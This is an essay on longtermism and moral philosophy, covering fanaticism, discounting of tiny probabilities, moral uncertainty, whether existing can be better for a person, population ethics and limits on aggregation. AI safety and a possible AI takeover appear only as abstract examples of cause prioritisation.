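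Hayden Wilkinson thinks the alternatives are probably worse. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *In Defence of Fanaticism*, anyone who rejects fanaticism has to choose, besides the problem with the chain of trades, between absurd sensitivity to tiny changes in probability and a kind of inconsistency between high and low stakes. For example, someone might prefer a 10% chance of saving 100 lives to saving 5 for certain, but reverse that preference if both numbers of lives were a billion times larger. Wilkinson also raises a difficulty about distant events.

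Jacob Barrett, an editor of *Essays on Longtermism*, takes the other side in his working paper *In Defence of Moderation*. He argues that some arguments for fanaticism succeed only against less plausible versions of the moderate view, and that others also cause trouble for fanatics. The St Petersburg game partly supports him, since it shows that fanatics can't keep every attractive principle, but it doesn't make timidity any easier to accept.

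Christian Tarsney has proposed a more permissive theory. It requires you to choose one option over another only if the first *stochastically dominates* the second, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose you can either save 5 people for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 100. Neither option dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least 5 and the second is more likely to save at least 100. But we are also very unsure how much value there is in the rest of the world. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble can give the world as a whole a better chance of reaching every level of value, and the theory then requires you to take it. If the gamble's chance of success is tiny enough, it may not dominate even then, and you can rationally accept or refuse it, so the theory permits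 fanatical choices but doesn't always require them.

The case for longtermism may require making such choices. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how much harder making a predictable difference gets further into the future. Longtermism does well if one maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Otherwise, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious.

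A forum reply to the 2025 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, tries to defend discounting. Its author would add up the small losses of probability over a series of trades instead of judging each trade alone, and would stop once the chance of a payoff fell below the threshold. The weight given to a probability would also shrink smoothly to zero as it approached the threshold. The rule is reasonable for someone facing the devil, but it is still timid, since at some point it rules out accepting a tiny loss of probability, whatever the payoff. Smoothing doesn't remove the long shots just above the threshold either, because if value has no upper limit, a large enough payoff makes up for any weight greater than zero. The author accepts some of this, and sees always preferring a chance above the threshold to one below it as more of an advantage than a flaw.

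### Society's chances and a donor's

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the chances involved in longtermism may not be small enough to worry about. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt. On their estimate for AI safety, a society that spends $1 billion has a better chance than that of making a difference. For one donor, the chance is far smaller:

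| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe this century | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion of spending prevents one | 1 in 100,000 |
| A $10,000 donation prevents one | 1 in 10 billion |

The last figure assumes that a donation does good in proportion to its size. The 2021 paper mistakenly gives the total spending here as $10 billion, which would make the donor's chance one in 100 billion, but its answer of one in ten billion matches the $1 billion it uses elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill concede that ordinary life offers few comparisons for probabilities this small. The closest they find is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they suggest that people may not wear seatbelts for that reason.

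The seatbelt comparison is weak even for society. As *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out, people give up almost nothing by putting on a seatbelt, while fanaticism involves giving up something of great value. At $4,000 a life, the same $1 billion would buy enough bednets to save 250,000 people. A society that spends the money on AI safety instead has a 99.999% chance of not preventing a catastrophe. That might still be the right choice, but people's willingness to wear seatbelts doesn't show that it is.

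A high risk from AI doesn't remove the worry about fanaticism either. Even if the risk were 5%, the median estimate in the survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, a donor's chance of preventing the catastrophe could be minute.

Someone who discounts small probabilities therefore has to decide which of these probabilities to discount. Standard tail discounting applies to the probabilities of different outcomes for the world. With a threshold of one in a million, a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe counts whether or not anyone donates, so even a tiny reduction in its probability counts too. To dismiss the donation, someone would have to apply the threshold to the probability that the donation makes a difference. Greaves and MacAskill's discussion of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds, suggests a reason not to do this. They think an ambiguity-averse altruist should apply that aversion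 to how the world turns out, not to their own contribution.

Kosonen reaches a similar result by looking at what people can achieve together. A hundred thousand donors who give $10,000 each provide the whole $1 billion, but if each of them ignores their own tiny chance, nobody gives. The forum author agrees and compares this to driving, where each mile is very safe but the lifetime risk of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100, so a policy of wearing a seatbelt makes sense. A commenter replied that if you talk yourself out of wearing a seatbelt today, you may do the same tomorrow, but your decision about a donation has much less influence on what everyone else gives. This is a good objection to the analogy, though it leaves open whether people have moral reasons to judge their actions jointly.

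Discounting tiny probabilities could still limit how much money should go to the far future. If there will be 10²⁴ future people, a $4,000 project that lowers extinction risk by more than 1 in 10²⁴ has a higher expected value than saving one life with bednets. The forum author would ignore a reduction of 1 in 10²⁰ and buy the nets. That choice would arise only after the best projects had all the money they could use, so it hardly affects what to fund now.

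### Uncertainty about morality itself

Fanaticism also arises for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Greaves favours *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, which treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Suppose you are 90% confident in a theory on which option X is better than Y by 1 unit, and 10% confident in one on which Y is better by 100. The expected gain from choosing X is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and from choosing Y is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so on this approach you should choose Y. On a rival approach, *my favourite theory*, you should follow the theory you find most probable and choose X. Greaves thinks most people already behave roughly as her approach recommends, since they usually follow their favourite theory but hesitate when an option is only slightly better on that theory and absolutely awful on another.

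The main objection is that the two theories don't share a unit. A theory that forbids murder and a theory that adds up suffering each rank your options, but neither specifies how much suffering is as bad as one murder. Greaves accepts that any exchange rate will be somewhat arbitrary. She doesn't think this refutes the approach, because people face the same difficulty when they choose probabilities with little evidence. She thinks there is no single method and people have to settle the comparison for themselves, a view she called idiosyncratic.

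Wiblin worried that a very improbable theory could then dominate decisions if it implies enormous stakes. Greaves had no definite answer, and said this already happens with uncertainty about facts. The problem looks worse given Beckstead and Thomas's argument that if you handle uncertainty about value with expected utility theory, any credence in a fanatical theory makes you a fanatic, even if you are 99% sure that fanaticism is false.

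Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explored bargaining theory partly in the hope of avoiding this. The idea is to treat moral theories as people negotiating over what you should do. They used the standard *Nash bargaining solution*, which starts from what each party would get if talks broke down and chooses the option with the largest product of gains over that point. In this example, you have equal credence in two theories:

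| Option | Gain on theory 1 | Gain on theory 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 49 |

Nash bargaining picks Z. If theory 2 multiplies all its numbers by a million, every product grows by the same factor, so Z still wins. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness with the raw numbers would switch the choice to Y. Nash bargaining therefore stops a theory from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers.

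But a simpler method also selects Z. It rescales the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on each, then maximises expected choiceworthiness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that Nash bargaining was extremely similar to this kind of approach, and where the two differed, expected choiceworthiness seemed to do better. Bargaining also can't help someone who is certain of a single theory that favours long shots, because it requires at least two theories.

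Greaves concluded that some people had made overblown claims for the "parliamentary model", a looser proposal associated with Bostrom that treats moral theories like parties in a parliament. She allowed that a different, equally precise model of such a parliament might handle fanaticism better.

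## Which moral views support the conclusion

Greaves and MacAskill's figures for asteroids and pandemics count every future person who never gets to live as a loss, as the total view does. On a person-affecting view, extinction may leave only the people it kills worse off. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) sums up this outlook as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives", and notes that on some such views extinction might even be good.

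The choice between these views depends partly on whether it can be better for a person to exist than never to have existed. *Existence comparativists* think it can. Greaves told Koehler and colleagues that she was "pretty sympathetic" to this view, which fits the common feeling of being lucky to have been born. Most philosophers who write about the question reject the view, and many think the comparison makes no sense.

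### Can existing be better for someone?

Greaves and John Cusbert examine the usual argument against comparativism in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022). It has two premises, which Greaves illustrated with Rob Wiblin:

1. Whether world A is better for Rob than world B doesn't depend on which world is the actual one.
2. "A is better than B for Rob" describes a relation between A, B and Rob. Relations hold only between things that exist, so the sentence can be true only in a world where Rob exists.

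Suppose Rob has a good life in A and is never born in B. By the second premise, it can't be true in B that A is better for him, so by the first premise, it can't be true in A either. A therefore isn't better for Rob than B, however good his life is in A.

Greaves's reply is that the argument proves too much. Consider three worlds:

| World | Rob |
|---|---|
| A | Exists and gets an education |
| B | Exists, gets no education and is worse off |
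| C | Was never born |

Even people who reject comparativism agree that A is better for Rob than B. But Rob doesn't exist in C, so the second premise implies that "A is better than B for Rob" isn't true there. By the first premise, it isn't true in A or B either. The same reasoning applies to anyone who might not have been born, so nothing could ever be better for anybody. An opponent could restrict the first premise to the two worlds being compared, which would exclude C. Greaves and Cusbert see no reason to accept the restricted premise but not the full one.

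They think we should reject the second premise because grammar is a poor guide to what must exist for a sentence to be true. "The average woman has 2.2 children" seems to describe a particular woman, but it reports a calculation about all women. "A is better than B for Rob" might also mean something other than what its grammar suggests. Greaves admitted that this argument is a little uncomfortable, because "Rob talks to Hilary" clearly requires Rob to exist, and people seem to decide which kind a sentence is based on what they already think of comparativism.

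The reanalysis that she and Cusbert develop furthest compares lives instead of persons. A life in this sense is a complete way things could go for someone. Rob's actual life is lived once, and the life in which he got no education is lived zero times. "A is better than B for Rob" then means that the life Rob has in A is better than the life he has in B, so the relation holds between two lives and no longer includes Rob himself. In C he has what Wiblin called a null life, the absence of any life. Existing is better for Rob if his actual life is better than the null one.

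Koehler thought the same problem remained, because if the null life doesn't exist, comparing it with a real life is no easier than comparing Rob's existence with his non-existence. Greaves answered that everyone already compares lives that nobody lives, such as Rob's life without an education. In her view, lives are abstract, like numbers, and can exist without anyone living them. She agreed that the null life is peculiar, since perhaps nobody could live it, and that people can reasonably disagree about whether it is comparable with other lives. But the principle that relations hold only between things that exist doesn't settle that disagreement.

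This answers Koehler's objection but leaves a related one. The pleasures and disappointments in an uneducated life explain why it is better or worse than another life, but a null life contains nothing, so it is hard to see what could make it worse than a happy one. In *The Value of Existence*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) suggest asking what a person's guardian angel would prefer for that person's sake. The angel would prefer a happy life to no life, and no life to a miserable one, without having to assign any level of wellbeing to a non-existent person. They concede that this may be circular, because "for that person's sake" might just mean "in view of what is better for that person".

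### Other answers

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz keep the second premise and reject the first. They say that if Rob exists and has a good life, existing is better for him than never having existed. But if he had never existed, that would not have been worse for him, because there would have been no Rob. They think this sounds strange only because we are used to comparing outcomes in which the person exists either way. Greaves and Cusbert call this kind of view *variantism*, because the truth of the comparison varies from one world to another. Greaves objected that whether a sentence comparing two worlds is true shouldn't depend on which of them is actual.

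Variantism does avoid a claim that many people find hard to accept. Koehler pointed out that a full comparativist has to say it is worse for the three children she might have had that she didn't have them. Greaves agreed, and said she didn't find this very weird. Accepting the claim doesn't require us to add up the misfortunes of countless possible people to work out how good the world is, because comparativists can count the wellbeing of anyone who doesn't exist as zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject that too, because they think only someone who exists can have any level of wellbeing, even zero.

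But variantism makes it harder to describe extinction as a loss to future people. If humanity died out, that would not be worse for any of the people who would otherwise have been born. A variantist can say only that if those people had been born, existing would have been better for them than never existing.

*Glad to be alive* (2023) defends comparing existence with non-existence for people who exist. Ingmar Persson extends the comparison to merely possible people, arguing that never existing is worse for them than a good life would be. Bykvist and Campbell call this claim "seemingly paradoxical" in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than not existing even though a happy life is not better. This asymmetry matters for longtermism because, if it holds, preventing a future full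 of misery could spare people something bad, but preventing extinction would not benefit the happy people who come to exist as a result.

Greaves and Cusbert disagree about whether comparativism is true. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* lists both as proponents of the view, but they jointly conclude only that it is coherent and that the usual arguments against it fail.

### From comparativism to the total view

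Greaves said that comparativists will find it hard to avoid something like the total view. An example with invented numbers shows why:

| World | Population | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | The same 10 at 100, plus 1,990 people at 1 | 2,990 |
| 3 | 2,000 people at 1.5 | 3,000 |

If a life at level 1 is better than no life, World 2 is better than World 1 for 1,990 people and worse for nobody, so it is hard to deny that World 2 is better overall. World 3 has as many people as World 2, with higher average wellbeing and perfect equality, so it seems better still. It follows that 2,000 people whose lives are barely worth living are better than 10 who flourish. This is an example of the *Repugnant Conclusion*, a well-known consequence of the total view. Greaves and Cusbert point out that one can take this argument as a reason either to doubt comparativism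 or to find the conclusion less repugnant.

But comparativism doesn't entail the total view. A theory that gives extra weight to the worse off before adding up wellbeing can rank the three worlds in the same order. A comparativist could also deny that benefits to merely possible people count when we rank worlds. The total view doesn't require comparativism either, since one can think that a world with more happiness is better without thinking that it is better for anyone. Wiblin said he tends to think about ethics this way. The dispute therefore matters most to people with person-affecting views.

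### Improving future lives

Greaves wanted to correct the impression that longtermism is only for people who hold the total view. Nearly every view in population ethics favours making future people happier if their number stays the same. People who reject the total view therefore have a reason to support AI safety work, which might prevent a permanent takeover under which huge numbers of people would live badly. Greaves and MacAskill add that this reason would remain even if future lives were going to be bad overall and preventing extinction would therefore do harm. Climate change may be another example, because Greaves and colleagues think it could slow economic growth and leave civilisation poorer indefinitely.

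The argument is easiest to accept if the same people will exist either way, but they probably won't. An AI takeover would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the good future and the bad one would soon contain different people. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss a similar choice between a future in which everyone has an excellent life and one in which everyone has a hellish life. The two future populations are equally large, with no members in common, and people alive now do equally well either way. Anyone who thinks that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing, and that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, has to say that the excellent future is no better than the hellish one.

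Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider this clearly wrong. For the same reason, Greaves and MacAskill reject as implausible "narrow" person-affecting views, on which outcomes with different populations are incomparable. "Wide" versions match each person in one future with someone in the other and compare their wellbeing, so the excellent future is better. Greaves's argument therefore doesn't work on every view, but the views on which it fails are hard to believe.

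It is much less clear whether anyone can bring about such an improvement. Greaves said that when she and MacAskill wrote about this approach, it was "painfully obvious" that everything they were saying was "an awful lot more speculative" than the case for reducing extinction risk.

The AI estimate from 2021 also becomes much less certain without the total view. It covers AI-caused extinction and every AI catastrophe at least as bad. Someone who doesn't think it is a loss when people are never born can count only the catastrophes in which many people live badly. If these make up one in 100 of the catastrophes, and improving each of those lives is worth as much as saving a life, the lowest estimate falls from 100 lives per $100 to 1, still 40 times the figure for bednets. If they make up one in 10,000, it falls to 0.01, less than half the figure for bednets.

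The argument also depends on who would live in these futures. Greaves and MacAskill say a ruling AI's workforce might consist almost entirely of other AIs. If those AIs were not conscious, a takeover that replaced humanity would be a form of extinction, and the argument would depend mainly on futures in which a ruler keeps a large human population.

### The worst off and the distant future

*Prioritarians* think that a benefit matters more if the recipient is badly off. Since economic growth will probably make future people richer, this seems to favour helping the poor today. Greaves replied that the answer depends on which futures a project is meant to improve. If work on AI safety makes a totalitarian future less likely or less terrible, the people it helps may be much worse off than anyone alive now. Prioritarianism then gives their interests more weight, even if that future is improbable.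 It gives no extra weight to projects that make an already comfortable future slightly better.

A *pure time preference*, which gives future wellbeing less weight just because it comes later, would weaken the argument far more. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate would defeat it. Riedener calculates in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that if wellbeing loses 0.01% of its importance every year, our interests are more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people a million years from now.

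Few philosophers accept such a preference. Greaves and colleagues ask whether you should save one person from torture in ten years' time or two people from torture in a hundred. Saving the two seems clearly right, but if wellbeing loses 1% of its importance each year, doing so is worth only about 81% as much as saving the one. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of discounting specialists in which 38% supported a rate of zero.

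Riedener also considers whether we may care less about far-future people because we have no relationship with them. Relationships may justify favouring friends and family, but we have none with most people alive today either, and their interests still matter considerably. If a quadrillion strangers needed help, their needs would outweigh almost anything else.

Riedener argues that caring equally about far-future people would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, partly because we know so little about what they will value. He concludes that we should do much more for the far future than we do now, but that we often ought to help our contemporaries even when a longtermist project would do more good. The argument seems weaker when the aim is to prevent misery, because we can appreciate how bad agony is without knowing what else people will care about.

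### What we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill also try to persuade people who deny that we must always do what is best. Their argument has two premises:

1. If a great deal is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option that is close to best.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.

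So in those decisions we ought to choose an option that is close to best. If strong longtermism is right about which options are best, these are the ones that do the most for the far future.

Greaves defended the first premise with the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch, which you should break to save a life but not to go to a better party. Our permission to put our own interests first also seems to depend on what is at stake. Greaves and colleagues say that you needn't ruin your clothes to fetch a child's football from a pond, but you must wade in if the child is drowning. Greaves and MacAskill say that in wartime people may even lose their usual permission to consume luxuries, live with their families and avoid serious danger.

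To support the second premise, Greaves argued that if longtermist projects are better than the alternatives at all, they are probably better by a huge margin, because the benefits of each depend on such different considerations that rough equality would be a strange coincidence. But the two can come out close in Thorstad's model. With a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, the 2021 assumptions make AI safety only about twice as good as bednets, which may not be enough to override a person's other reasons.

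Koehler asked what happens if the required sacrifice grows with the stakes, for instance if a good long-run future required everyone to live in extreme poverty for 500 years. Greaves said we aren't in that situation. Most people who face the question have a modest sum set aside for doing good and only have to decide where to give it. Greaves and MacAskill think rich societies should also spend more on the far future, because these societies are nowhere near any plausible limit on how much morality can demand. They deny that their argument justifies atrocities, because constraints against those are close to absolute and there is almost always another way to achieve much the same good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

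Another objection is that we have no strong duty to produce benefits that also change who comes into existence. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the example of climate change. Most of its expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are, yet governments clearly ought to act. The reply is strong because few critics would give up the duty to limit climate change.

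Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* raises a more difficult problem. Many people who reject consequentialism think there are limits on adding up small claims. For example, curing any number of headaches may never be more important than saving one person's life. Curran argues that each future person has only an extremely weak claim on our help, because our efforts are so unlikely to affect that person. The objection challenges the inference that we ought to pursue longtermist projects because they do the most good. It allows that they may do the most good, and it doesn't discount future lives.

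Suppose that $4,000 spent on bednets protects 1,000 people and saves one of their lives, so each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the one saved. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the same amount spent on AI safety gives any particular future person at most a 1-in-25-billion chance of benefiting. The claims of the people the bednets protect are therefore at least 25 million times stronger. If weak claims can't add up to outweigh much stronger ones, the number of future people makes no difference.

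*Contractualism*, on which acts must be justifiable to each person they affect, is the best-known theory of this kind. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* finds it largely incompatible with longtermism. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, named after the Against Malaria Foundation, proposes that contractualists judge charities by the strength of the claims they meet per dollar. People alive now have a claim to protection from an AI catastrophe, but it is also weaker than the claim to a bed net. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, $1 billion spent on AI safety raises each living person's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the gain from a net in the example.

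Greaves and MacAskill discussed limits on aggregation in 2021. They describe a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon footprint. In each case the expected benefit to any one other person is tiny, yet in at least some of these cases the person clearly ought to act. They think the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall. A critic could reply that the Briton ought to fight because it would be unfair to leave the fighting to others, a reason that doesn't depend on adding up tiny benefits.

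In a footnote, they concede that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and that this may be an important difference from choosing between helping the near and the far future. A donor who funds AI safety instead of bednets gives up such a chance, or something close to it. Nobody knows in advance whose lives the nets will save, but each person who would sleep under one has a much stronger claim than anyone in the far future.
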